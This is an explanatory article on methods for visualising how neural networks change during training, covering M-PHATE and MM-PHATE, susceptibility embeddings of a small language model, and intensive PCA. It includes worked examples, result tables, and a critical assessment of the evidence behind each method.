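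Suppose the units respond similarly at epoch 1 (a₁ = 0.6) and have grown apart by epoch 2 (a₂ = 0.2), while each has kept an affinity of 0.4 to its earlier self. The row sums are 2, 2, 1.6 and 1.6, and dividing by them gives the diffusion operator:

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.3&0.2&0\\0.3&0.5&0&0.2\\0.25&0&0.625&0.125\\0&0.25&0.125&0.625\end{pmatrix}.$$

A walker at A in epoch 1 can't reach B in epoch 2 in one step, but it can get there in two steps by either of two routes. It can switch units and then move forward in time, with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, or move forward and then switch, with probability 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.025. The total two-step probability is 0.085. M-PHATE compares different units at different epochs only through indirect routes like these.

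### From the kernel to the picture

The kernel has a row and a column for every unit at every epoch. A network with 192 units and 300 epochs has 57,600 points, so its kernel has 3.3 billion entries, which would fill about 26.5 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Each point can have links only to itself, to the 191 other units at the same epoch, and to the same unit at the 299 other epochs, so at most 491 entries in a row are non-zero, less than 1%. Storing only those entries is easy. The rest of the computation is harder, because the random walk fills in the zeros as it takes more steps, and PHATE then needs a distance between every pair of points.

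M-PHATE avoids this with landmarks, a shortcut from the PHATE software. The software groups points with similar links into clusters, then runs the random walk and the multidimensional scaling on the clusters alone. It then places each point at the average of the cluster positions, weighted by how strongly the point links to each cluster. Gigante and colleagues used 3,000 landmarks (the PHATE default is 2,000), which cut the table of distances from 3.3 billion entries to 9 million. With about 19 points per cluster, the averaging probably also smooths each unit's path a little.

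In one of the developers' runs, 192 units recorded over 200 epochs gave 38,400 points, and M-PHATE took about 306 seconds to process them. Building the multislice kernel took 12 seconds, the landmarks 104 and the final scaling 126. M-PHATE sets the number of random-walk steps automatically. It used 35 steps in this run and 51 for the same architecture trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Two M-PHATE plots being compared may therefore have been smoothed by different amounts.

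The formula that Gigante and colleagues give for PHATE's distance compares the logarithms of the walkers' probabilities, but they ran their experiments with PHATE's parameter γ set to 0, which makes the software compare square roots instead. Under the square root, a change from 0.0001 to 0.0002 counts about a thirtieth as much as a change from 0.1 to 0.2. This makes the picture less sensitive to very small probabilities, which are often noise, but PHATE can no longer distinguish long distances from very long ones.

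### The test on handwritten digits

Gigante and colleagues tested the method on a network with three layers of 64 units, trained for 300 epochs on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. The network reached 96% accuracy on held-out images. In the M-PHATE plot, the points run from early epochs to late ones, with large jumps at first and smaller steps later. In the later epochs, units that respond most to the same digit begin to cluster. Units from different layers often end up close to one another.

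Gigante and colleagues then compared PHATE with diffusion maps, Isomap and t-SNE, running each method once with the multislice kernel and once in its standard form, which treats the 57,600 points as unrelated. Isomap and t-SNE need distances rather than affinities, so for the multislice versions they gave each link a length equal to minus the logarithm of its affinity and used the length of the shortest path between two points as the distance.

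Their main score is neighbourhood preservation, the share of a point's nearest neighbours in the original activations that are still among its nearest neighbours in the picture. They computed it among the units of one epoch and, separately, among the epochs of one unit. They also computed the rank correlation between how fast each unit moves in the picture and how fast the validation loss changes. The table gives the results from the preprint of their paper. The last row shows the average results expected if the points were placed at random.

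| Method | Kernel | Same epoch, 10 neighbours | Same unit, 10 neighbours | Same epoch, 40 neighbours | Same unit, 40 neighbours | Correlation with change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHATE | Multislice | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| PHATE | Standard | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Diffusion maps | Multislice | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Diffusion maps | Standard | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
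| Isomap | Multislice | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Isomap | Standard | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| t-SNE | Multislice | 0.13 | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| t-SNE | Standard | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.94 | −0.04 |
| Random placement | – | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0 |

M-PHATE, in the first row, has the best within-epoch scores and the highest correlation with the loss. Its within-epoch score of 0.26 is five times chance, but it means that only two or three of a unit's ten nearest neighbours are still among its nearest ten in the plot. Readers should therefore check the activations before concluding that two units side by side in an M-PHATE plot respond alike.

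Standard t-SNE follows a single unit through time only very slightly better than M-PHATE, scoring 0.96 and 0.94 against 0.95 and 0.93, but it does so without any special links between a unit and its past. The multislice kernel makes t-SNE slightly worse on this measure, although it improves every other method on every measure.

The standard methods follow single units fairly well but do little better than chance within an epoch, probably because a unit changes little from one epoch to the next. Its nearest neighbours among all 57,600 points are then mostly its own states at nearby epochs. A standard kernel with few neighbours links each unit almost only to itself, and the data split into 192 separate strands with little to fix their positions relative to one another. The multislice kernel also links each unit to other units at the same epoch, which connects the strands. Its main contribution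 is therefore to relate the units to one another, since the activations already contain the continuity in time. The *M-PHATE* page describes the balance between the two kinds of link as the key to tuning the method.

These scores come from one training run of one network, with no estimate of how much they would vary. The standard versions of Isomap and t-SNE ran at their default settings, while M-PHATE's developers chose its settings. Large gaps such as 0.26 against 0.05 would probably remain in a fairer comparison, but smaller ones, such as 0.26 against 0.19 for diffusion maps with the same kernel, are less certain.

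### What the construction builds in

The kernel links each unit to its own past and future states. If every unit's states were half as far apart, the width ε would also halve and the affinities would stay the same. A network that hardly changes over 300 epochs therefore gets links across time as strong as those of a network that changes a great deal. Because the method partly builds in a smooth path for each unit, that smoothness is weak evidence about learning.

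M-PHATE's kernel does not use the order of the epochs, so it would link a unit at epoch 3 to itself at epoch 250 as strongly as to itself at epoch 4 if the unit responded the same way at epochs 4 and 250. When M-PHATE arranges the epochs from early to late, the order comes from gradual change in the activations. *Temporal PHATE*, a related package for time series, uses time explicitly by adding a second kernel based on the data's autocorrelation, meaning how similar the data are to themselves after a given delay.

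The zeros in the kernel also affect the plot. Suppose unit B goes through the same series of response patterns as unit A, but 40 epochs later. An ordinary kernel could link the matching states and lay the two paths on top of each other. M-PHATE links A to B only at the same epoch. This favours plots in which all units advance together, so an orderly progression of colours from early to late epochs is weak evidence that the units develop in step.

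Two of M-PHATE's four creators have since acknowledged part of this in *Multiway Multislice PHATE* (Xie, Kohler-Voinov and colleagues, 2024). The paper extends the method to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time. It lists among the extended method's limitations that it "encodes continuity across time and epochs", and warns that abrupt restarts or extreme learning rates may make its pictures harder to interpret.

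### Separating learning from drift

A control for M-PHATE needs units that change gradually without learning anything. One could replace each unit's responses with a random walk whose steps are as large as the real ones, run M-PHATE on the result, and compute the same scores. Any feature that appears in both the real and control plots is not evidence of learning.

Another option is to shuffle the epochs separately for each unit. This keeps every unit's links to itself but pairs, for example, unit A at epoch 10 with unit B at epoch 200. Any structure that survives must come from the units' individual histories, and groups that disappear must have depended on the units' activations at the same epoch. Shuffling whole epochs is less informative because the kernel doesn't use their order, so only the colours change.

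Neither Gigante and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues report a control of either kind. Gigante and colleagues trained networks on random labels and on images of random pixels, but those networks were still learning to fit their data.

The first usage example on the *M-PHATE* page is the closest thing to a drift control. It generates 50 points with 25 coordinates each, adds independent random numbers to every coordinate over 100 steps, and passes the result to M-PHATE. The example is meant to show how to call the software, and it includes a plot but no scores or comparison with a trained network.

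Some results of such a control can be calculated. After s and t steps of this random walk, with s smaller than t, a point's coordinates have a correlation of about √(s/t). By the distance formula for z-scored data, the point moves about 3.8 units between steps 1 and 2 but only 0.5 between steps 99 and 100. The steps shrink because each one is added to a longer accumulated history, which z-scoring rescales to a fixed size. Gigante and colleagues saw large early jumps followed by ever smaller steps in their network and interpreted them as convergence, but this random walk also produces that pattern.

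This makes the correlation of 0.81 with the change in loss weaker evidence of learning. Validation loss typically falls fast at first and then slowly, so any motion that slows down will tend to correlate with it. M-PHATE still displays the slowing better than the methods it was compared with, but that comparison doesn't show how much of the slowing comes from learning. A real network starts with non-zero activations, which makes the effect of drift less sharp than in the example. Only a measured control could show how much of the 0.81 remains after accounting for drift.

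Xie and colleagues came closer to a control with MM-PHATE, their version for recurrent networks, in which each point is one unit at one sequence step and epoch. They simulated units driven by a textbook system that comes to rest when a parameter is negative and runs in a steady loop when it is positive. The parameter rose from −1 to 2 over the simulated epochs for six units and stayed at −1 for four others. MM-PHATE drew the later epochs of the six as a coherent loop and gathered the four into a compact cluster. Links to a unit's own past evidently don't stretch an unchanging unit into a long path. But the four units neither learned nor drifted, so the test cannot distinguish learning from drift.

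In the same test, PCA, t-SNE and UMAP mainly showed the loop growing. Xie and colleagues attribute MM-PHATE's better result to its sensitivity to the underlying dynamics. However, MM-PHATE z-scores its data, which removes differences in size, while they mention only centring for the other methods in this test. Part of the advantage may therefore come from the z-scoring rather than the kernel.

They also scored the methods on a real recurrent network with 20 units, trained to classify the reaching movements of monkeys from recorded brain activity. All 20 units over 600 steps per sequence and 200 epochs would have given 2.4 million points, so they kept only some of the epochs and 100 of the steps. Among the units at one step and epoch, MM-PHATE preserved 76% of the ten nearest neighbours, compared with 67% for t-SNE and 66% for PCA. Chance would give 53%, because each unit has only 19 possible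 neighbours. For a unit's path through the sequence, locally linear embedding did slightly better than MM-PHATE with five neighbours, and MM-PHATE did best with more. Their paper also includes pictures labelled M-PHATE, but these don't test M-PHATE itself, because the procedure they describe runs ordinary PHATE on the last step of each sequence, without the multislice kernel.

Researchers could run both missing controls on activations they have already recorded, without further training. Embedding 38,400 points takes about five minutes.

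## What have these pictures shown about forgetting, generalisation and internal structure?

In 2019, M-PHATE's developers used it in two studies of small image classifiers, one on networks that learn several tasks in turn and the other on networks that generalise well or badly. Later researchers extended the method to recurrent networks, and others drew related pictures for a small language model. These pictures are most convincing when a simpler measurement, made without the embedding, confirms the interpretation.

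### Forgetting at task switches

A network that learns one task after another tends to get worse at the earlier ones, because the weight changes that help with the new task undo those that helped with the earlier ones. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and continual learning is the attempt to avoid it. Gigante and colleagues split MNIST into five tasks, each a choice between two digits. They trained a network with two layers of 400 units on each task in turn, for four epochs each, and recorded its activations every 50 batches.

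The experiments used three scenarios. In the task scenario, each task has its own pair of output units, which in effect identifies the task for the network. In the domain scenario, all five tasks share one pair. In the class scenario, the network has ten outputs and must choose among all ten digits. This is by far the hardest scenario, because during any one task the network does best by never predicting the other tasks' digits.

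The experiments combined each scenario with three training schemes. Two were the standard optimisers Adam and Adagrad, which are rules for turning errors into weight changes. The third, Naive Rehearsal, uses Adam but fills half of every batch with stored examples from earlier tasks.

In the M-PHATE plots, the units of networks trained with plain Adam tended to rearrange abruptly when the task changed. Gigante and colleagues called this a structural "collapse" and claimed that the best networks kept their arrangement. One of their NeurIPS referees could not tell from the plots which networks had done better, and asked for a number to support the claim.

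They calculated their number by clustering the units in the plot before and after each switch and comparing the two clusterings with the adjusted Rand index. This is 1 if the clusterings are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance. They averaged the index over the four switches, several numbers of clusters and 20 random seeds. Each cell of the table gives the final validation loss, averaged over all five tasks, followed by the index.

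| Scenario | Naive Rehearsal | Adagrad | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.047 / 0.741 | 0.104 / 0.772 | 0.042 / 0.716 |
| Domain | 0.709 / 0.719 | 0.462 / 0.768 | 1.062 / 0.740 |
| Class | 2.904 / 0.614 | 1.884 / 0.632 | 4.156 / 0.466 |

Gigante and colleagues report a strong negative correlation between the index and the loss, but print it as 0.94, without the minus sign. The nine pairs have an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of −0.95, but a rank correlation of only −0.68. The pairs are the same in the preprint and the conference version.

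The two coefficients differ because the class scenario has both the highest losses and the lowest indices. Without it, the ordinary correlation for the remaining six pairs is −0.12 and the rank correlation is +0.09, so the relationship almost disappears. The task and domain scenarios have the same average index, 0.74, but the average loss is nearly twelve times as high in the domain scenario. Within the task scenario the relationship is even reversed, since Adam preserves its clusters least well and has the lowest loss.

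The fairest comparison is between Adam and Naive Rehearsal, because they share an optimiser and differ only in the stored examples. In the class scenario, Rehearsal keeps the clusters better and has the lower loss. In the domain scenario, it has the lower loss but keeps the clusters slightly worse. In the task scenario, it keeps the clusters better but has a slightly higher loss. The network with the better index therefore has the lower loss in one scenario out of three.

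These results support a narrower claim than the original one, that hidden units rearrange most in the scenario where networks forget most. The same referee doubted that M-PHATE led to conclusions that one wouldn't reach from the validation loss, and the nine pairs don't remove that doubt. Gigante and colleagues later repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and reported a correlation of 0.86, again without the minus sign. The index also comes from clusters in the plot, and clustering the activations directly would show whether the embedding is needed.

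The plots do show something the loss cannot, which is how the two layers differ. In every plot, the first layer collapsed more than the second. The second layer also changed mostly in the first two or three of the 16 recordings for each task, while the first layer kept changing throughout. Anyone with the recorded activations could check this by measuring how far each layer moves between recordings, but the plots are the only published evidence.

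### Spread and generalisation

In the second study, Gigante and colleagues tested whether M-PHATE plots distinguish networks that generalise from networks that memorise. They trained eight networks, each with three layers of 128 units, for 300 epochs. Six learned to classify MNIST digits: one without regularisation, one with dropout, two with penalties on large weights (L1 and L2) and two with the same penalties on large activations. An L1 penalty grows with the size of a weight or activation, and an L2 penalty grows with its square. They trained the seventh network to classify digits with randomly shuffled labels and the eighth to label images of random pixels.

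"Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks" calculates the variance of the points at each epoch in each network's M-PHATE plot and adds up the variances over all epochs. It compares this total with the generalisation gap, which is the validation loss minus the training loss.

| Network | Generalisation gap | Spread in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | −0.09 | 382 |
| L1 penalty on weights | 0.02 | 141 |
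| L2 penalty on weights | 0.03 | 50 |
| No regularisation | 0.04 | 46 |
| L1 penalty on activations | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| L2 penalty on activations | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Random labels | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Random pixels | 0.92 | 0.03 |

The rank correlation is −0.98, so the networks with the widest spread had the smallest gaps. When Gigante and colleagues repeated the experiment with plots built only from training images, the correlation was −0.95. If this held up more widely, one could estimate how well a network generalises without setting any data aside. They also report −0.97 for CIFAR-10.

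The table divides into two groups of four. One has gaps of 0.04 or less and spreads of at least 46, while the other has gaps of 0.11 or more and spreads below 0.5. Any measure that separated these groups would give a rank correlation of about −0.76 on average, even if it ordered the networks within each group at random. The rest of the correlation depends largely on gap differences of one to a few hundredths. Dropout's negative gap may also be partly an artefact, since training software usually computes the training loss with some units switched off, which raises it.

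The random-label network also probably does not show what memorisation looks like. If the loss was cross-entropy, the usual choice for classifiers, a network that has learned nothing about the true labels of ten equally common digits has an average validation loss of at least 2.30. If this network had memorised its shuffled labels, its training loss would have been near zero, and the gap between training and validation loss would have been about 2.30 or more. The reported gap is 0.15, so the training loss was still at least 2.15 and the network had hardly begun to memorise. By the same reasoning, the random-pixel network had only partly memorised its training data. The narrow spread of both networks may reflect how little they had learned.

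#### Can spreads from separate plots be compared?

M-PHATE embeds each network separately, with its own kernel widths and number of random-walk steps, so the plots may not share a scale. The scales aren't completely arbitrary, though, because these experiments used the square-root version of PHATE's distance, which has a maximum. Two points are that far apart when random walks from them have no destinations in common. How close they come to this maximum depends on the number of steps, because longer walks overlap more.

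In the two runs with known step counts, the dropout network got more steps than the ordinary one. Extra steps should shrink the spread, so they probably don't explain why the dropout network's spread was so wide. But the size of the spread is not very stable. In the repeat with training images, the dropout network's spread was 59 instead of 382, below the 77 of the network with an L1 penalty on its weights, although the dropout network's gap was again −0.09. Using the same number of steps for every network would make the comparison cleaner.

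A narrow spread is harder to interpret. Gigante and colleagues propose that a memorising network needs units that respond to minute details, so most units are inactive for most images and look alike. The kernel could also produce a narrow spread, because it scales each unit's distances by the distance to its second-nearest neighbour at the same epoch. If all units are equally far apart, every affinity between them is e⁻¹, or 0.37, however large that distance is. A random walk then moves easily between all the units, and the plot places them close together.

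A narrow spread could mean that the units all respond alike or that they all respond in unrelated ways. A wide spread needs tight groups of units, since a unit twice as far away as the second-nearest neighbour has an affinity of e⁻³², which is effectively zero. The spread therefore measures grouping more than diversity. Unrelated responses are a plausible explanation for the random-pixel network, because its inputs have no shared structure for units to pick up. Computing the average correlation between units would distinguish the two cases and test whether a measure that needs no embedding predicts the gap equally well.

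### Recurrent networks and MM-PHATE

In MM-PHATE (Xie et al., *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026), each point represents one unit at one sequence step and epoch. The kernel links a unit to the other units at the same step and epoch, and to itself at all other steps and epochs.

#### Tests on simulated units

Xie and colleagues also tested whether MM-PHATE can tell different kinds of dynamics apart. They simulated three units driven by a Hopf bifurcation, in which units go from rest to a steady loop, and three driven by a pitchfork bifurcation, in which one resting state splits into two. The control parameter rose from −1 to 2 over 101 epochs of 80 steps each. MM-PHATE separated the two groups, even after the team smoothly bent the coordinates of both systems, which changes the recorded numbers but not the kind of dynamics.

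Xie and colleagues then ran a control in which both groups followed the same loop trajectories, but one group had its coordinates bent. MM-PHATE separated these groups too. Since a change of coordinates alone can cause separation, the separation in the earlier tests is weak evidence that the method detects the kind of dynamics. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not invariant to such changes. They point out that the loop stayed recognisable in both groups and that PCA and t-SNE distorted it more, but they judged this by eye.

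#### What the monkey network learned

The main application is to the 20-unit network that Xie and colleagues trained to distinguish eight reach directions using brain recordings from monkeys. The network is an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it remembers. It reached 74% accuracy on validation data, from a dataset of only 193 reaches.

They measured how widely the 20 units scatter in the embedding at each sequence step and epoch, and called this "intra-step entropy". It hardly changed until epoch 30. Between epochs 30 and 50, as accuracy began to climb, it fell for early steps and rose for later ones. From epoch 50 to 90 it rose for most steps. After about epoch 90, when validation accuracy had levelled off and the network was starting to overfit, it kept rising for early steps but fell for later ones. They concluded that the network was moving task information towards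 the end of the sequence, while irrelevant variation increased in the early steps.

They tested this in three ways that don't use the embedding:

- They trained simple linear classifiers, known as probes, to read the reach direction from the hidden state at each step. For late steps, accuracy on test data rose to a stable plateau. For early steps, it peaked around epochs 50 to 60 and then declined.
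- They hid either the early or the late part of the input from the trained network. With only the early part, accuracy peaked in mid-training and then fell. With only the late part, it improved gradually. Late in training both versions did about equally well, and both did much worse than the network with the full input.
- They estimated the mutual information between the hidden state and the reach direction, which counts all the information about the label, including any that a linear probe would miss. It was consistently higher for late steps.

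Among these studies, this is the best example of a picture that other measurements later supported. The probes confirm that early and late steps begin to differ at around the epochs where the entropy changes. However, a recurrent network accumulates evidence as it processes its input, so one would expect its later states to contain more information about the answer even without the picture. The tests were also not fully independent of the embedding, because Xie and colleagues placed the boundary between "early" and "late" at step 350 of 600, where the entropy curves diverged.

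The entropy also can't show whether a change is useful. Xie and colleagues interpreted the wider scatter of late steps from epoch 30 to 90 as task-relevant structure, and the wider scatter of early steps after epoch 90 as irrelevant variation. In this study the embedding shows when and where the scatter increased, but only the probes and the mutual information justify treating the two increases differently.

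#### Two groups of units

Xie and colleagues measured each unit's "inter-step entropy", which is how widely its points scatter over the steps of a sequence. Some units' points stayed widely scattered throughout training, meaning that those units responded differently at different steps. Other units' points became less scattered late in training. A clustering algorithm divided the units into groups of 12 and 8. When the team built a smaller network from each group, the network made of units with more scattered points was substantially more accurate on training and validation data.

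Here the picture led to a prediction about which units matter, and a performance test supported it. There is no comparison with randomly chosen groups of 12 and 8 units, which would show how much of the difference comes from the choice of units and how much from group size.

The test meant to validate inter-step entropy is harder to accept. Xie and colleagues compared the measure with the true behaviour of the simulated loop system. They report that as the loop appears, entropy rises in the true system but falls in the MM-PHATE embedding, yet they count this as agreement. Either one of these descriptions is wrong or the embedding's entropy changes in the opposite direction to that of the system it is supposed to reflect. The interpretation of high inter-step entropy depends on this test, but the result for the smaller networks doesn't.

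#### Recognising human activities

The findings were also tested on a 30-unit LSTM trained for 1,000 epochs to recognise six activities, such as walking and sitting, from smartphone motion sensors. It reached 84% validation accuracy. Around epoch 7, the direction in which points move through the embedding over the course of a sequence reversed, just as accuracy rose sharply. Later in training, the units' scatter at late steps in the sequence levelled off and then dropped as validation performance improved.

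Epoch 7 would have stood out from the accuracy curve alone. The embedding also shows that the network's path through a sequence reorganised at that epoch, which could not be inferred from accuracy.

In the monkey network, the late-step scatter did not level off and drop alongside better validation performance. Xie and colleagues suggest that the networks differ because the motion data are simpler: 6 principal components explain 95% of their variance, compared with 35 for the monkey data. The networks' designs may also matter. The monkey network flattens the LSTM's output before classifying it, which suggests that its classifier receives the output from every step. No such layer is described for the activity network, so its classifier probably receives only the last step's output. That would push information towards the end of the sequence regardless of the data.

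The size of the kernel limits how far the method can scale. Xie and colleagues propose subsampling as a remedy and leave attention-based models, such as transformers, to future work.

### The development of a small language model

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) also pictures a transformer during training, but reverses the roles that units and inputs have in M-PHATE. Each point is an input, which consists of a token (a word, part of a word or other short piece of text) and the text before it. The input is described by how it relates to the model's attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones.

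The coordinates are "susceptibilities". The susceptibility of head C for a token y after a context x is

$$\chi^{C}_{xy}=-\operatorname{Cov}\left[\phi_C(w),\;\ell_{xy}(w)-L(w)\right].$$

The covariance is taken over random perturbations w of the trained weights, chosen so that those that raise the overall loss L are exponentially rare. The term ℓ_xy is the loss on this token, and φ_C is the rise in overall loss from perturbations confined to head C. If the susceptibility is negative, changes to the head that harm the model overall tend to make this token less probable, which suggests that the head helps to predict it. If it is positive, the head tends to suppress the token. The susceptibility approximates how a version of the LLC restricted to one head changes when the token becomes slightly more common in the data.

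The model has about 3 million weights and two layers of eight heads, so every token in context has 16 coordinates, one per head. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues had already divided this model's development into stages. Wang and colleagues embedded the tokens with UMAP at four checkpoints, from step 900 to step 49,900, and coloured them by type, such as the start of a word, a number or a space.

#### A known circuit

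The points form a long, thin shape that the team calls the "rainbow serpent". It is long because the first principal component accounts for most of the variance, 98.8% at step 900 and 95.2% at the end. This component orders tokens by their average susceptibility over all heads, so most of the shape can be seen from one number per token, without an embedding.

The serpent's width is more informative. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the serpent thickens and separates into coloured bands, with "induction" tokens along one side. The model can predict these tokens because they repeat an earlier sequence, as when "the cat" appears a second time. The attention heads that make these predictions form the induction circuit. Earlier studies of this model, using scores designed to detect the circuit, had found that it develops at about this time.

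Wang and colleagues supported the visual impression with PCA. Among induction tokens, the second principal component's share of the variance rose from 2.3% to 6.4% over the same period. In the first layer, this component depends most strongly on the heads that attend to the previous or current token, which the team counts as part of the circuit. In the second layer, it depends least on the induction heads. The link to individual heads is therefore less direct than the match in timing. The picture matched the timing that was already known, and this result doesn't depend on UMAP.

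#### A structure nobody had looked for

A group of spaces and line breaks detaches from the serpent's body by step 9,000 and later rejoins it, forming what the team calls the "spacing fin". Nobody had noticed it in this model before. The fin consists of spacing tokens that follow other spacing tokens. Tokens further out in the fin have more spacing tokens before them on average, and some are in runs of hundreds.

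The team found that the group stays separate when UMAP considers 125 neighbours per point instead of 45. They also averaged the susceptibilities without UMAP and found that the averages change steadily with the number of preceding spaces. The fin is therefore a feature of the susceptibilities, not an artefact of UMAP. Similar shapes appeared in three other models trained from different random starting points.

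Wang and colleagues infer that the model has learned to count spaces, probably using many heads, though they acknowledge that they can't yet explain how. The evidence for counting is weaker than the evidence for the fin. In a long run of spaces, the next token becomes easier to predict, so the susceptibilities might follow the model's growing confidence even if it isn't counting. To test this, one could compare runs of different lengths in which the model is equally confident, or check whether its predictions change at the lengths where indentation in code usually ends.

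The fin may also depend on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, because the one used here often leaves spaces as separate tokens. Wang and colleagues list this and the model's small size as limitations, and leave open whether such pictures would reveal new structures in larger language models.

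## How does intensive PCA compare whole networks by their predictions?

Intensive PCA (InPCA) can put networks of different designs on the same map because it treats each checkpoint as a single probability distribution over the answers to a fixed set of inputs. M-PHATE, which maps the hidden units of one network, and the "rainbow serpent", which maps tokens through one model's attention heads, cannot do this.

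### From many predictions to one distribution

Suppose a classifier assigns "cat" a probability of 0.9 for one photograph and 0.6 for a second, with "dog" as the only other label. Multiplying the probabilities for each of the four possible label sequences gives 0.54 for cat–cat, 0.36 for cat–dog, 0.06 for dog–cat and 0.04 for dog–dog. These add up to 1, so the two predictions together form one distribution over sequences.

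With N inputs and C labels, there are C^N sequences. A network with weights w gives the sequence y₁, ..., y_N the probability

$$P_w(y_1,\dots,y_N)=\prod_{n=1}^{N}p_w^n(y_n),$$

where p_w^n(c) is the probability that it assigns to label c for input n. Multiplying is legitimate because a network with fixed weights handles each input separately. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 have 10^50,000 possible label sequences, but nobody has to list them, since the N(C − 1) free probabilities determine all the rest. For ImageNet, a larger image collection with 1,000 labels, Mao and colleagues used 50,000 images, which gives 49.95 million coordinates.

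The formula depends on the weights only through the probabilities, so networks of any size and architecture become points in the same prediction space. The space also contains points that don't correspond to any network, and two of these serve as landmarks. Ignorance, P₀, gives every label a probability of 1/C on every input, and truth, P\*, gives the correct label a probability of 1.

### Why ordinary distances saturate

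A common way to compare two distributions p and q starts from their overlap, the sum of √(p·q) over all outcomes. The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no outcome in common. The square roots of a distribution's probabilities are the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1, and the overlap is the cosine of the angle between two such points. In the form Mao and colleagues give, the Hellinger distance is 2(1 − overlap), the squared straight-line distance between the points.

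This distance can't exceed 2, and with many inputs almost every pair of networks is close to that limit. The overlap of two distributions over sequences is the product of their overlaps on the separate inputs, and a product of many numbers below 1 is close to zero. The table shows the Hellinger distance between two networks that have the same overlap on every input.

| Overlap on each input | 1 input | 100 inputs | 50,000 inputs | Minus log of overlap, per input |
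|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.19 | 2.00 | 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.27 | 2.00 | 0.010 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.105 |

With 50,000 inputs, two nearly identical networks are as far apart as two that clearly differ. If all the networks are equally far apart, a flat picture can't show anything about them.

A path runs into the same problem, as Teoh, Quinn and colleagues (2019) explain in *Visualizing probabilistic models in Minkowski space with intensive symmetrized Kullback-Leibler embedding*. A path through many distributions that barely overlap can be very long, but it must stay on a part of the sphere where no two points are more than a quarter circle apart. The path can only fit by curling into new dimensions, and showing M mutually distinguishable distributions takes about M − 1 axes. A training run that passes through many distinguishable states is such a path.

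### The intensive distance

Quinn and colleagues found their remedy while studying the Ising model of magnetism. They saw that four independent copies, or replicas, of a small magnet crowd onto the sphere much as a single larger magnet does. If adding replicas causes the crowding, removing them might cure it. Two distributions with overlap z have an overlap of z^N after N replicas, so the squared distance per replica is proportional to (1 − z^N)/N. Quinn and colleagues let N shrink to zero:

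$$\lim_{N\to 0}\frac{1-z^N}{N}=-\log z.$$

A fraction of a replica has no physical meaning, but the formula works for any positive N. With 100 replicas, a pair with overlap 0.9 and a pair with overlap 0.5 both have a distance per replica of 0.010. With one replica, the distances are 0.1 and 0.5. With a tenth of a replica, they are 0.105 and 0.67. As N approaches zero, they approach 0.105 and 0.69. Apart from a constant factor, this limit is the distance that Bhattacharyya published in 1946.

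Physicists call a quantity intensive if it stays the same when the system doubles in size, as temperature does. Quinn and colleagues could only hypothesise that a cure for too many replicas would also work for systems that have many dimensions to begin with. For a classifier the step is easier to justify, because its distribution is already a product over inputs, and each input acts much like a replica. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and dividing by N turns the sum into an average:

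$$d_B(P_u,P_v)=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sqrt{p_u^n(c)\,p_v^n(c)}.$$

Using every input twice leaves this distance unchanged.

The distance from a network to the truth is half its cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers minimise during training. With ten labels, the distance from ignorance to truth is 1.15. For small changes, the distance agrees with the Fisher information metric, the standard measure of how easily neighbouring distributions can be told apart by sampling, so it is sensitive to changes near certainty. On one input with two labels, raising a probability from 0.50 to 0.51 moves the network by 0.00005, while raising it from 0.99 to 1 moves it by 0.005, a hundred times as far. InPCA therefore spreads out networks that have almost finished training, even when they all label every image correctly.

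### Coordinates that subtract

InPCA puts these distances through classical MDS, using d_B where MDS would use a squared distance. For m checkpoints, let D be the m × m table of distances, and let L be the matrix with entries 1 − 1/m on the diagonal and −1/m elsewhere. Double centring and eigendecomposition give

$$W=-\tfrac12\,LDL=U\Lambda U^{\top},\qquad X_{ik}=\sqrt{|\Lambda_k|}\;U_{ik},$$

where X_ik is the k-th coordinate of checkpoint i. The eigenvalues Λ_k can be negative, so InPCA orders them by magnitude, regardless of sign. The coordinates reproduce the distances through a signed sum of squares:

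$$\sum_k \operatorname{sign}(\Lambda_k)\,(X_{ik}-X_{jk})^2=d_B(P_i,P_j).$$

Coordinates with positive eigenvalues add to the distance, as usual, and those with negative eigenvalues subtract from it. Separations in space and time also count with opposite signs in special relativity, so physicists call the two kinds of coordinates "space-like" and "time-like" and the space they form a Minkowski space.

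Three predictions on a single input with two labels are enough to produce a time-like coordinate. Let A be (1, 0), B (0.9, 0.1) and C (0.5, 0.5). The Bhattacharyya distances are 0.053 between A and B, 0.112 between B and C, and 0.347 between A and C. Since they stand in for squared distances, the corresponding lengths are their square roots, 0.230, 0.334 and 0.589. Going from A to C by way of B would then cover 0.564, which is shorter than the direct route. No three points on a sheet of paper, or in any Euclidean space, can do that. Double centring gives

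$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.076&0.011&-0.087\\0.011&-0.002&-0.009\\-0.087&-0.009&0.096\end{pmatrix}.$$

In ordinary MDS, each diagonal entry is a point's squared distance from the centre, and B's entry here is already negative. The eigenvalues are 0.175, −0.005 and 0, which leads to these coordinates:

| Prediction | Space-like coordinate | Time-like coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| A (1, 0) | 0.278 | 0.032 |
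| B (0.9, 0.1) | 0.032 | −0.055 |
| C (0.5, 0.5) | −0.311 | 0.023 |

For A and B, the squared space-like difference is 0.0604 and the squared time-like difference is 0.0077. Subtracting the second from the first gives the correct value, 0.0527. Someone judging the distance from a plot of the three points would add the two squares instead and get 0.0680, which is 29% too high.

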